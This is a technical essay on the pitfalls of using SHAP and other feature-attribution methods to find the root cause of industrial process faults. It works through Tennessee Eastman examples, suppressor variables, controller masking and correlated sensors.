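A linear model shows when this matters. *CIMLA* (2023), a paper on comparing causal networks, gives the SHAP score for a linear model with independent inputs as φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − the average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the model's coefficient. If the average comes from normal operation, the signed mean over a fault period is wᵢ times the variable's average shift. A step fault that moves a valve to a new position therefore gives the valve a large signed mean, while a random fault that pushes it equally far in both directions gives it a signed mean near zero. *CIMLA* instead uses the root mean square of the scores, which gives large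 scores more weight than the absolute mean does.

This cancellation is less of a danger for a PCA detector. The score for SPE is (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ). If all readings swing to the opposite side of the normal mean, both factors change sign and the product stays the same.

Signed means have a theoretical advantage over absolute means because they still add up to the average output minus its baseline. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) shows that if the output is the probability of the correct class, the signed means over labelled data divide the model's accuracy among its inputs, so each mean measures how much that variable helps the model recognise the fault. Absolute means have no such interpretation, and *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes their use as heuristic.

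Taking absolute values also cannot undo cancellation within a single sample. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) shows this with the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), the Shapley value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂. For the sample (1, −1), this is 1 − 1 = 0, although resetting x₁ to zero would change the output from −2 to −1.

The question of signs also arises when a model reads a stretch of recent history instead of one moment. Each sample in the study by Li and colleagues holds 22 variables at 20 time steps, so every variable has 20 scores to combine. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) adds up the signed scores over a window of 50 steps. This is often sensible. If a network responds only to the change in a temperature, a steady reading 4 units above the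 baseline may score +4 at the latest step and −4 at an earlier one. The signed sum is 0, which is right because the steady reading had no effect on the output, whereas adding absolute values would give 8.

### Which samples to average

Averaging 100 independent scores reduces the noise by a factor of 10. In a plant, however, neighbouring samples resemble each other. If the correlation between consecutive scores is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further sample, 100 samples carry about as much information about the average as 5 independent ones (100 × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 5), and the noise falls only by a factor of about 2.3.

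However, averaging discards the order of events. Suppose the root-cause variable scores 5 in the first 10 of 100 samples, then drops to 0 because a controller has brought it back to normal. A symptom variable scores 0 in those 10 samples and 2 in the other 90. The averages are 0.5 and 1.8, so the procedure selects the symptom as the root cause. Taking absolute values changes nothing because none of the scores is negative. Using the root mean square narrows the gap to 1.58 against 1.90, but the symptom still ranks higher.

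In this example, the variable with the highest average score depends on the length of the window. Over the first n samples, with n above 10, the root-cause variable averages 50/n and the symptom averages 2(n − 10)/n. The two are equal at n = 35, so averaging identifies the root cause only if the window is shorter than 35 samples. An engineer cannot know this crossover point in advance. If the detector also takes 10 samples to raise the alarm and the window starts at the alarm, the root-cause variable scores zero throughout. The same number of samples can also cover different lengths of time. A window of 100 samples covers five hours in the standard Tennessee Eastman data, recorded every 3 minutes, but one hour in the data of Li and colleagues, recorded every 36 seconds.

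Some studies do not use consecutive samples. *LiteInception* (2026), a framework for diagnosing aircraft faults, averages over 30 randomly chosen, correctly classified samples of each fault. Using only correctly classified samples probably leaves out many from the start of a fault, when its effects are still small and the classifier is most likely to miss it.

Some methods keep information that is lost when scores are averaged over samples. Zhuo and colleagues plot each fault sample as a separate point beside the variable's name, which shows how the samples differ but not their order. Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) keep the order in *Sequence-Aware Inline Measurement Attribution for Good-Bad Wafer Diagnosis*. Their method switches a silicon wafer's measurements from baseline to actual values once, in the sequence of the production steps, and plots the running total against time. A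 sudden jump marks a suspect step. A wafer passes through its steps in a known order, but a chemical plant with recycle streams has no single order to follow.

Mishra and colleagues measure how early and how persistently the root-cause variable appears among the top-ranked variables. E is 1 if it appears immediately and falls towards 0 the longer it takes. A is the share of the fault period during which it is among the top-ranked variables. In the example above, the root-cause variable ranks first immediately but only for 10 of the 100 samples, so E = 1 and A = 0.1, and their harmonic mean is 0.18. On data from a small water-treatment plant under deliberate attack, Kernel SHAP reached a harmonic mean of 0.064 for the top three places, and the best method in the study reached 0.504. Calculating E and A requires already knowing the root-cause variable, so they help researchers compare methods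 but cannot help an operator during a fault.

### Putting scores on a common scale

Some variables have high scores even when nothing is wrong, perhaps because their measurements are noisy. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) therefore compares each variable with its own past:

Zᵢ = (Aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Aᵢ is the variable's score during the fault (in that paper, a measure of how improbable its reading was), and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the same score in normal operation. For example, a variable whose score rises from its usual 2 ± 1 to 3 has a Z of 1. A variable whose score rises from 0.1 ± 0.1 to 0.6 has a Z of 5, so it ranks higher despite its lower score. However, a signal that hardly ever moves has a tiny σᵢ, so a trivial change can rank it first. The paper adds a small constant to the denominator.

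Another kind of normalisation subtracts the average score across all variables from each variable's score, then divides by the spread of the scores. This makes two methods easier to plot side by side and keeps each method's ranking of the variables. But a score of zero then means an average contribution instead of no contribution, and the scores no longer add up to the model's output.

### Two methods on one classifier

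Gravanis and colleagues combined several of these choices when they compared integrated gradients with SHAP. Their classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence of samples, and its inputs were all 53 variables of the Tennessee Eastman process. They averaged the scores over the first 100 fault samples and then normalised the averages. They justified the averaging by arguing that the plant's controllers keep neighbouring measurements similar. However, that similarity limits how much noise the averaging removes, and it does not make the first sample similar to the hundredth.

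For many faults the two methods highlighted the same variables, and the results made physical sense. When the A feed failed (Fault 6), both pointed to the command to the A feed valve, and when the supply of C lost pressure (Fault 7), both pointed to the valve for that stream. They differed on Faults 8, 12, 18 and 20. Gravanis and colleagues published the full scores for Fault 11, as an example of agreement, and for Fault 8, as an example of disagreement:

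| Fault | Variable | Integrated gradients | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Command to the reactor's cooling-water valve | **5.01** | 4.00 |
| 11 | Reactor temperature | 4.34 | **5.74** |
| 11 | Outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water | 2.11 | 0.65 |
| 8 | Outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water | **6.37** | 1.60 |
| 8 | Command to the reactor's cooling-water valve | 1.62 | 0.85 |
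| 8 | Compressor work | −0.18 | **5.04** |
| 8 | Outlet temperature of the separator's cooling water | −0.24 | 2.28 |
| 8 | Stripper temperature | 0.27 | −3.19 |

On Fault 11, SHAP and integrated gradients agree on the three leading variables, but SHAP ranks the reactor temperature first and integrated gradients rank the valve command first. Naming only the top variable therefore gives a different answer with each method, and neither answer is the physical disturbance. Li and colleagues chose the reactor temperature as the correct answer, so SHAP counts as right and integrated gradients as wrong. If they had chosen the valve command, integrated gradients would count as right instead.

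On Fault 8, integrated gradients and SHAP differ in more than the order of their top variables. Three signals (the compressor recycle valve command, the stripper steam valve command and the agitator speed) all score −0.18 with integrated gradients and −0.41 with SHAP. They also share a value on Fault 11. Signals that contribute nothing would produce this pattern, so these values probably correspond to a contribution of zero. If so, integrated gradients attributed nothing to compressor work, the variable that SHAP ranked first.

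The stripper temperature's rank depends on whether the sign of its score counts. Its SHAP score of −3.19 is far below −0.41, the probable zero point, which means the averages were signed, since absolute values could not go below zero. It therefore ranks last of the 53 variables, but by distance from −0.41 it would rank second, at 2.78, ahead of the separator's cooling water at 2.69. Fault 8 disturbs the composition of stream 4, which enters the plant at the stripper.

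Gravanis and colleagues suggest that SHAP may be more informative on Fault 8, because its two leading variables deviated more from normal than those of integrated gradients. They expect larger deviations close to the root cause, since the control system absorbs them further away. This is weak evidence, because an engineer can measure deviations from normal without any attribution method, so the larger deviations only show that SHAP agreed with a simpler ranking. The assumption about control is also doubtful, because controllers absorb deviations in whatever they control, near the fault or far from it, as with the reactor temperature when the cooling water is too warm. Gravanis and colleagues also list Fault 8 among the faults that affect the reactor indirectly, and integrated gradients, not SHAP, picked two reactor variables. The case therefore gives no good reason to prefer either method.

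### Testing the gap between first and second place

Taking the maximum always produces a name, even if the leader is ahead by a hair. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide a test for this. When the runner-up is the leader's closest rival, it reduces to

z = (Φ₁ − Φ₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the individual scores and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of samples. The leader passes at the 95% level if z exceeds 1.96. Suppose the averages are 1.2 and 1.0, both standard deviations are 1 and there are 100 samples. Then z = 0.2/√0.02 = 1.41, and the lead could be chance. Solving the formula for n shows that it would take about 192 samples to confirm a gap of this size.

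The test assumes that the samples are independent, which consecutive plant readings are not. With the correlation of 0.9 from the earlier example, even a z of 5 would not be convincing. To allow for this, an engineer can cut the fault period into blocks of consecutive samples, repeatedly resample the blocks with replacement, recompute the averages each time and count how often the same variable ranks first. If the plant has records of separate occurrences of the same fault, using those is better still.

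However, a variable with a clear lead may still not be the root cause. In the example of the early root-cause variable and the late symptom, z is about 8 in favour of the symptom, and the symptom would also rank first in about 93% of resamples drawn as ten blocks of ten samples. Both checks can detect noise in the average, but not that the average was the wrong summary to use.

SHAP adds noise of its own, because it usually draws its baselines and its sets of variables at random. Goldwasser and Hooker explained 30 loan applications from the German Credit data set, and for more than a quarter of them could not confirm the top variable at the 95% level. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept a trained model fixed and ran Kernel SHAP five times on each record, with a different draw of 100 baselines each time. On German Credit and a diabetes data set, the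 variable that usually ranked first did so in 96–97% of the runs. But on a larger credit data set, two runs on the same record had different top variables 42.9% of the time.

The scores barely changed in these experiments, but they were so close together that even tiny changes reordered them. A small numerical error therefore does not guarantee a stable ranking. Replacing the random baselines with a few cluster averages made the rankings much steadier, but the resulting rankings often differed from those computed with the full set of baselines. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs. Their figures are for individual records, so averaging over many fault samples should reduce this noise considerably.

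### Retraining the model

Averaging over samples does not remove the randomness of training. A neural network starts from random weights, and a new random seed can produce an equally accurate model that relies on different variables. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, retrained models 20 times on records of medical shipments with 47 input variables. For each pair of runs, they compared the five highest-ranked variables, dividing the number in both lists by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree model, but 0.38 for a neural network, or between two and three shared variables out of five. The overlap between different types of model was only 0.44, although their accuracies were within four percentage points.

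A high correlation between two whole rankings is weak evidence that they put the same variable first. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) found average rank correlations between seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for a neural network. In the freight study, rankings from different models correlated at 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because all the models ranked the same unimportant variables low.

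Correlated inputs make the problem worse. If two thermometers carry the same information, a model may rely on one and, after retraining, on the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that no ranking of such variables can simultaneously reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every variable in a definite order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. Plants have many correlated signals. Li and colleagues counted 14 pairs with a correlation above 0.7 among 22 Tennessee Eastman measurements.

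Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least five models and testing whether the gap between two variables' scores is large compared with its variation from model to model. If it is not, averaging the scores of 25 or more models makes reversals in the variables' order rare, and variables that the models use interchangeably should share a rank. This is practical for a plant because the engineer can train the models before any fault occurs.

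These measurements come mostly from finance, freight and sport, so they show that rankings can be unstable but not how unstable they are in a chemical plant. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, report nearly perfect stability for SHAP on power-system faults. That result may not settle the question, because they changed the inputs slightly and did not retrain the model, and their network had only six inputs, which leaves less room for rankings to differ.

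### Naming several candidates

If the top-ranked variable is not clearly ahead, the engineer can report a short list instead. Goldwasser and Hooker's method can test whether the top five variables are the right five, in any order, which is often easier to confirm. A list also suits faults with more than one acceptable answer. For Fault 14, a sticking cooling-water valve, Zhuo and colleagues accept three root-cause variables: the reactor temperature, the valve command and the cooling-water outlet temperature.

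A longer list helps only if the ranking is better than chance. On the water-treatment data, Mishra and colleagues' best method found 54% of the true sensors in its top three and 69% in its top ten. Kernel SHAP found 5.5% and 13.8%, respectively. The plant has 51 signals, so choosing at random would find 5.9% on average with three picks and 19.6% with ten.

*LiteInception* computes the top five variables under each of four attribution methods and keeps those that appear in all four lists. This removes quirks of a single method, but all four methods explain the same model, so they can all rank highly a variable that the model relies on even though the fault did not start there. Applying this rule to the two methods of Gravanis and colleagues on Fault 8 leaves one variable, the outlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water, but the disturbance was in the composition of a feed that enters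 at the stripper.

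## Why a variable that drives the model's output need not have caused the fault

Even when several methods agree on a stable ranking, it identifies only the inputs that moved the model's output. To repair the plant, an engineer needs to know which physical condition, had it been normal, would have prevented the fault. A variable can strongly affect the model's output without having helped cause the fault.

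### Interventions on the model and on the plant

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, write the question about the model in the notation of causal inference, where do(X = x) means that someone sets X to x instead of just observing it there. Let Y be the model's output, S a set of inputs and R all the other inputs. The quantity from which SHAP computes its scores is then

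v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_R)]

Janzing and colleagues separate the true features of an object from the inputs of the algorithm. A reactor's temperature is a true feature, and the number the model receives is a copy of it. Overwriting the copy changes the model's output but not the reactor's temperature. They stress that they are "not talking about the causal relation between any features in the real world", where the thing a model predicts may itself cause the features. This is usually the case in fault diagnosis, where the fault changes the readings and the readings change the output. An attribution score covers only the effect of the readings on the output.

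The engineer's question has a different form:

qᵢ = P(F = 0 under do(Cᵢ = cᵢ⁰) | F = 1, x)

F is 1 if the plant leaves normal operation and 0 otherwise. Cᵢ is a physical condition, such as the temperature of a water supply or the state of a valve, and cᵢ⁰ is its normal state. So qᵢ is the probability that the plant would have stayed normal if Cᵢ had been normal, given that the fault occurred and the instruments recorded x. The instruments need not record Cᵢ itself, and changing Cᵢ also changes the conditions and variables that depend on it.

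Suppose a faulty heater overheats a stream, which then passes two thermometers. The model has learned to use only the second thermometer, and its output equals that thermometer's reading.

| Intervention | Model's output | State of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the upstream reading in the data | Stays high | Unchanged |
| Overwrite the downstream reading in the data | Falls to normal | Unchanged |
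| Restore the upstream temperature | Falls to normal | Normal throughout |
| Cool the stream just before the second thermometer | Falls to normal | Still too hot upstream |

An accurate attribution assigns 100% to the downstream reading because only that reading affects the model's output. But only restoring the upstream temperature removes the fault.

Janzing and colleagues used their formula to argue for marginal SHAP, because overwriting one input leaves the others unchanged. Conditional SHAP may look closer to the behaviour of a plant because it lets the absent inputs vary with the known ones, but it relies on correlation, which does not distinguish cause from effect. For example, a high temperature reading downstream makes a high temperature upstream likely, but heating the stream at the downstream thermometer would not warm it at the upstream one.

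### Fault 4, step by step

In Fault 4 of the Tennessee Eastman process, the reactor's cooling water arrives too warm, but the standard signals don't include its inlet temperature. The water's outlet temperature, XMEAS(21), and the reactor temperature, XMEAS(9), rise until the controller has raised the valve command, XMV(10), enough to bring the reactor back to its set point.

A heat balance shows where the signals end up. Write Q for the heat that the water removes, m for its flow, c for its heat capacity and U for the ease with which heat passes from the reactor to the water. If the water inside the cooling system is well mixed,

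Q = m c (T_out − T_in) = U (T_reactor − T_out)

Once the reactor is back at its set point, it gives off as much heat as before, so Q and T_reactor have their old values. By the right-hand side of the equation, T_out must then also return to its old value, so only the flow m can make up for the warmer inlet. Dos Santos and colleagues list normal values of 120.4 °C for the reactor, 94.6 °C for the outlet water and 41.1% for the valve command. If the inlet water warms from, say, 35 °C to 40 °C, the flow has to rise by a factor of (94.6 − 35)/(94.6 − 40) = 1.09. If flow is proportional to valve opening, the command settles at about 44.9%.

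| Stage | Inlet temperature (not recorded) | Reactor temperature | Outlet temperature | Valve command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 35 °C | 120.4 °C | 94.6 °C | 41.1% |
| Just after it | 40 °C | Too high | Too high | Rising |
| After the controller has settled | 40 °C | 120.4 °C | 94.6 °C | 44.9% |

An attribution method can attribute the alarm only to the variables in the last three columns, none of which caused the fault. In early samples the two temperatures can account for the alarm, while in late ones only the valve command can. Replacing that command with 41.1% in a late sample would make the data look normal, so the method attributes practically all of the alarm to the command. But holding the real valve at 41.1% would have left the reactor too hot. In the notation above, q is close to 1 for the inlet temperature and 0 for the valve.

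The valve and its controller work correctly throughout. The loop compensates for the warm water by moving the valve, and the plant's dynamics stay the same, so a method that looks for changed dynamics should find none. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) therefore uses the same fault to test specificity.

Since the true cause is missing from the data, researchers have to choose another variable as the right answer, and different studies have chosen each of the three symptom variables in the table. *Root-KGD* (2024), whose diagnosis method uses a map of the plant's equipment and streams, says that no variable records the inlet temperature. It labels XMV(10) as the root-cause variable because the controller adjusts the flow, and it then counts as correct a contribution plot that puts XMV(10) first. With this label, a method succeeds by finding the controller's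 response. *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening using combined transfer entropy and eigenvector centrality* (2019) treats the outlet temperature as the signal closest to the source, and its own ranking put that signal first. Li and colleagues chose the reactor temperature for Fault 11, in which the same inlet temperature varies at random.

Controllers mask other faults in similar ways:

- **Fault 5** is a step in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) reports that the flow of this water steps up and the separator warms, then returns to normal after about 10 hours, or 200 samples. An average over the first 100 samples would include this temporary warming, and an average over later samples would not.
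- **Fault 7** is a loss of pressure in a feed, for which the controller compensates through XMV(4). *LaplaceDiag* (2026) estimates how strongly each actuator affects the plant and looks for changes. It picked XMV(4) in 248 of 249 evaluations, and the paper calls this the affected actuator. That is a careful choice of words, because the valve has less effect at low pressure but is not broken.
- **Fault 3** is a step in the temperature of the D feed. *Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) argues that a detector should not raise an alarm for it at all, because the controllers keep the plant in its normal state.

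Fault 6, the loss of feed A, is more favourable because XMEAS(1) measures that flow directly, so the root-cause variable is in the data. But *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) found that this reading falls in almost the same way when an attacker commands the feed valve to close. The flow is the right variable in both cases, but the operator cannot tell from it whether the supply has failed or an attacker has closed the valve.

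The shape of a signal over time can sometimes separate causes that a ranking cannot. *Suppressing Spurious Causal Chains in Alarm-Triggered Alarm Phenomena* describes a simulation with a sticking cooling-water valve and a wrong ratio of A to C. Friction made the valve jump, so the water flow oscillated, and the reactor and outlet temperatures fluctuated with it. Warm water produces a lasting shift in the valve command, while a sticking valve produces oscillations. An engineer could distinguish these faults on a trend chart, but a list of average scores has the same few variables at the top for both.

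### A noisy cause and a quiet symptom

Even when the true cause is recorded, a model may rely more on a symptom that is measured with less noise. Suppose a fault raises two temperatures by 2 degrees each. One thermometer sits where the fault enters and the other sits downstream. Their noise is independent, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees for the first and 0.5 degrees for the second.

Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard rule for separating two classes, gives each variable a weight proportional to its shift divided by its noise variance:

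w₁ ∝ 2 / 2² = 0.5

w₂ ∝ 2 / 0.5² = 8

The classifier's weights for the root-cause and symptom variables are in the ratio 1 to 16, and no other linear classifier separates these fault data from normal data better. For a linear model, marginal SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all score a variable by multiplying its weight by its distance from the baseline. Both readings move by 2 degrees on average, so the root-cause variable gets about 6% of the total score and the symptom variable gets about 94%.

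These scores describe the classifier correctly, because the thermometer at the source adds little to its accuracy. If the noise is normally distributed and half the samples are faulty, the classifier is right 98.0% of the time with both thermometers, 97.7% with only the downstream one and 69.1% with only the one at the source.

More data would not help, since training would only bring the weights closer to 1 to 16. Scaling each variable by its noise would not help either. The weights would then be in the ratio 1 to 4, but so would the scaled shifts, so their products would still be in the ratio 1 to 16. A better attribution method would also give 6%, because that is the correct share.

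The wrong answer would even score better than the right one on the usual check of an explanation. Zhuo and colleagues measure consistency by replacing the highest-ranked readings with normal ones, one after another, and recording how quickly the output falls. Here the first replacement removes 94% of the difference, so the ranking scores very well on consistency even though it puts the root-cause variable last.

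This matters for procedures that use attribution to filter variables. dos Santos and colleagues keep the variables with the highest SHAP values before they look for causal links, and report that a model using as few as 10 of the 52 variables can match or beat one that uses them all. Good accuracy with ten variables is not evidence that they include the cause. In the example, dropping the root-cause variable lowers accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, and no later causal analysis could then identify that variable as the cause.

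### Suppressor variables

A symptom variable has at least some connection with the fault. A model can also rely on suppressor variables, which have no connection with the fault but help the model interpret other readings. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses a minimal example from earlier work by Haufe and colleagues that applies well to an industrial plant.

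Suppose a heat exchanger needs more steam when it is fouled, and also when the plant produces more. Let z be 1 if the exchanger is fouled and 0 if it is clean, and let η be the production rate relative to its average. In suitable units, the data are

steam flow: x₁ = z + η

production rate: x₂ = η

The production rate is unrelated to fouling, since operators set it according to demand. But a model that uses only the steam flow cannot distinguish fouling from high production, because both raise the steam flow. The model f = x₁ − x₂ can, because subtracting the production rate leaves exactly z. It detects every case of fouling and never raises a false alarm.

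Now take a fouled exchanger on a slow day, with η = −1. Fouling adds one unit of steam and low production removes one, so the steam flow is exactly average and the sample is (0, −1). The output is 1, as it should be. The scores depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Score of the steam flow | Score of the production rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean exchanger, average production: (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Clean exchanger, same low production: (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

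With the first baseline, the method gives all the credit to a variable that the fault did not affect, which might lead an operator to look for a problem with the feed. The second baseline gives the useful answer. An engineer who knows that the production rate matters can often find such a baseline, because plants usually record that rate.

Averaging the scores over many fault samples does not reliably remove the error. If the samples covered many production rates, the production rate's signed scores would cancel, because the rate would be above average about as often as below. But 100 consecutive samples may cover only a few hours at a single rate, in which case the same wrong score appears in all of them.

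Wilming and colleagues also worked out the general case, in which the two variables have noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. The best linear classifier has the weights

w₁ = α

w₂ = −α c s₁ / s₂

where α is a scaling factor. Unless c is zero, the suppressor variable has a weight, and the formulas for SHAP, integrated gradients and LIME all give it a non-zero score. Conditional SHAP does so as well. They point out that the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative variable. In this model that happens when, for example, c = 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, which gives a ratio of 2.4. This particular reversal depends on the units. If engineers scale each variable by its normal spread, as they usually do for plant data, the ratio becomes |c|, which is never above 1. The result for the slow day remains, because scaling does not change the scores of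 a linear model.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) explains the effect with a causal diagram in which the fault and the suppressor variable, here the production rate, both influence a third variable, here the steam flow. The fault and the production rate are independent, but once the steam flow is known, the production rate carries information about the fault, and a good model uses it.

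Haufe and colleagues proposed scoring an input by its covariance with the model's output instead of by its weight. The production rate then scores zero because it is independent of z. This rules out suppressor variables but not symptom variables, which vary with the fault and therefore with the output. In the thermometer example, the downstream reading would still score high.

The evidence on suppressors comes from constructed data. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports that many popular methods performed poorly on its benchmark, which is also linear and artificial. This shows that the error can occur in very simple models, but not how often it occurs in plants. Process data do contain many possible suppressors, since production rate, product grade and outdoor temperature all affect other readings without being signs of a fault.

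### Fault class smearing

Fault classifiers have a further reason to use variables that a fault left alone, because they have to tell the faults apart. Zhuo and colleagues call the result fault class smearing. (Smearing in contribution plots has a different origin, in the single output of a detector.)

Their example has N types of fault. Fault 1 shifts variable 1 by an amount f, Fault 2 shifts variable 2 by the same amount, and so on. Every variable has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Fisher's rule sets the weights for a fault according to how its average sample differs from the average over all classes. For Fault 1, variable 1 is far above its overall average. Variable 2 is slightly below its own, because Fault 2 has pulled that average up. Scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, the weights for a given fault are

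- N / (2N − 1) for the variable that this fault shifts
- −1 / (2N − 1) for each variable that another fault shifts
- 0 for variables that no fault shifts.

The negative weights make sense for classification, because a high value of variable 2 is evidence for Fault 2 and so against Fault 1. But these weights also give a score to variables that have nothing to do with the fault being diagnosed.

Zhuo and colleagues measure the smearing by adding up the absolute scores of these irrelevant variables and dividing by the score of the true one:

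- Plain gradients: (N − 1) / N
- Integrated gradients: (N − 1) / N × (σ / f) × √(2/π)

With 14 faults, as in the Tennessee Eastman tests, plain gradients give the irrelevant variables together 13/14 = 0.93 times as much credit as the true one. For a shift of three standard deviations, integrated gradients reduce this ratio to 0.93 × 0.27 = 0.25. They do so by multiplying by each variable's distance from the baseline, which is large for the shifted variable and small for the others.

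These ratios matter less for naming a single variable, because the misassigned credit is spread over 13 variables. The true variable's weight is 14/27, or 0.52, and each of the others has 0.04. In this example, smearing alone never changes which variable ranks first, but it can when the noise is unequal. If the true variable has a noise of 2 and one of the irrelevant variables a noise of 0.5, their weights are proportional to 14/2² = 3.5 and 1/0.5² = 4. Plain gradients then rank the irrelevant variable above the true one. Integrated gradients still rank the true variable first if the shift is 2, with average absolute scores of about 8.2 for the true variable and 1.6 for the irrelevant one.

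Part of the problem is the choice of output to explain. Before scaling, the weights for Fault 1 are proportional to (N, −1, −1, …) and those for normal operation to (−1, −1, −1, …). Subtracting the second from the first gives (N + 1, 0, 0, …), so only the true variable has a weight. In this linear example, explaining the *difference* between the fault output and the normal-operation output removes the smearing completely. This is not guaranteed for a neural network, but the difference is also closer to what the engineer wants to know.

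Zhuo and colleagues changed the baseline instead. Their method, ABIGX, adjusts the fault sample until the network's internal representation of it is close to the average for normal samples, then integrates the gradients between the adjusted sample and the original. They prove that this reduces smearing further in the linear example. To examine the problem with an ordinary baseline, they followed the straight path from a normal sample to a sample of Fault 6. Integrated gradients adds up all the gradients along this path. On one stretch, the network's confidence in other faults rose sharply, and the gradients were unrelated to XMV(3), the command to the A feed valve, which they count as a root-cause variable for this fault.

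### When the driver is also the cause

None of this means that attribution scores always miss the cause. The two kinds of intervention agree whenever correcting the true quantity would change no other recorded signal. The readings after the repair are then the old sample with one value replaced, so

f(readings after repair) = f(x with xᵢ replaced by its normal value)

An isolated sensor failure is the clearest case where the variable with the highest attribution is also the faulty one. Suppose a thermometer that only feeds a display begins to drift. Recalibrating it changes only its own reading. If all the other readings match the baseline, they score zero, and the method attributes the whole change in the model's output to the thermometer. Real readings contain noise, but a large enough drift will stand out.

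For this to work, several conditions have to hold:

- The root-cause variable is one of the model's inputs.
- The model's output responds to it. A classifier that never saw this sensor fail in training may not respond.
- The baseline is a normal state with the same production rate and settings.
- No controller, safety system or operator has yet acted on the wrong reading.

A process fault rarely meets the last condition for long. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* distinguishes a faulty sensor, which may leave the rest of the system unaffected, from a real fault, which can spread through connected variables. Even when a fault spreads, the highest-ranked variable may be close to the cause. Gravanis and colleagues find that when the A feed fails, both of their methods point to the command to the A feed valve. The controller opens the valve because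 it has lost flow, so the command is a reaction to the fault, but it leads the engineer to the right pipe. It can fairly be argued that this is often enough, but the attribution only helps locate the fault, and only if the controller acts near it.

The effects of a sensor failure can also spread. *A Model of Proactive Safety Based on Knowledge Graph* (2024) simulates a stirred reactor in which the feed temperature sensor fails at 200 seconds and reads too low. The plant responds by starting an upstream heater, which makes the feed too hot. At 550 seconds, an alarm reports that the tank is too hot. By then the controller has lowered the coolant temperature to its minimum, and the concentration in the tank is below its set point. The study's numerical record of the event contains only the coolant temperature, the tank temperature and the concentration. All three are symptoms of the feed sensor's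 failure, and the simulated operator responds to them by opening the cooling-water valve.

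## How correlated sensors split credit and pass it to one another

Plants often measure an important quantity more than once. A reactor may have three thermometers so that operators can still read its temperature when one fails, and its pressure, cooling flow and outlet temperature usually change along with that temperature. Because these readings are correlated, an attribution method can split the credit for one quantity among several sensors, so that none ranks high. It can also credit one sensor for a change that occurred in another.

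### Three thermometers and one symptom

Suppose a fault overheats a reactor, and the pressure in the next vessel rises as a result. The three reactor thermometers, t₁, t₂ and t₃, all record the quantity at which the fault entered. The pressure p is a symptom variable. A detector has learned the output

f = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + p

where each variable is a deviation from normal. During the fault, each thermometer reads 2 and the pressure reads 3. Marginal SHAP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients all give each thermometer a score of 2 and the pressure a score of 3. The usual procedure then names the pressure as the root cause, although the reactor temperature accounts for 6 of the 9 units.

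If the reactor had only one thermometer, a model with the same outputs would be f = 3t + p, and the thermometer would score 6 and rank first. The two spare thermometers therefore make the diagnosis wrong, even though all three work perfectly.

Training also affects the split. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two kinds of linear regression. The lasso sets many weights to exactly zero, so it tends to pick a few variables from a correlated group, while the elastic net spreads the weight over the group. With a lasso, one thermometer might get the whole score of 6 and the other two nothing. The ranking would then lead to the right vessel, but the score wouldn't mean that this thermometer differs from its neighbours.

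### Scoring groups of sensors

An engineer can avoid the split by scoring the three thermometers together. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, score each variable and then add up the scores within each group. They point out that a group can reach the top ten even if none of its members does. They form the groups by clustering the variables, using 1 − |τ| as the distance between two variables, where τ is their rank correlation. They do this once, on the training data, so that the groups are the same for every sample.

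*groupShapley* (2021) treats each group as a single player instead. All the variables in a group switch from baseline to sample values together, and the Shapley formula runs over groups. *Why Groups Matter* (2024) gives it for l groups:

φ_G = Σ [ |T|! (l − |T| − 1)! / l! ] × [ v(T ∪ {G}) − v(T) ]

Here T runs over all sets of groups that leave out group G. In the example, both approaches give the reactor temperature 6 and the pressure 3. They differ when variables interact. Suppose a model multiplies three deviations, each equal to 1, and two of them come from thermometers on one vessel. With a baseline of zero, each variable scores ⅓, so the vessel's scores add up to ⅔. If the vessel is a single player, it scores ½, because neither it nor the other variable can raise the output alone. Adding a third thermometer to the product raises the vessel's sum to ¾, but its single-player score stays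 at ½ however many instruments it has.

Grouping also reduces computation. With 52 variables in ten groups, there are 1,024 sets to evaluate instead of 4.5 quadrillion, which makes it feasible to compute exact values. To get attributions for individual instruments as well, an engineer can use the Owen value. *Shapley Sets* (2023) describes it as dividing the output among the groups by the Shapley formula, then dividing each group's share among its members in the same way.

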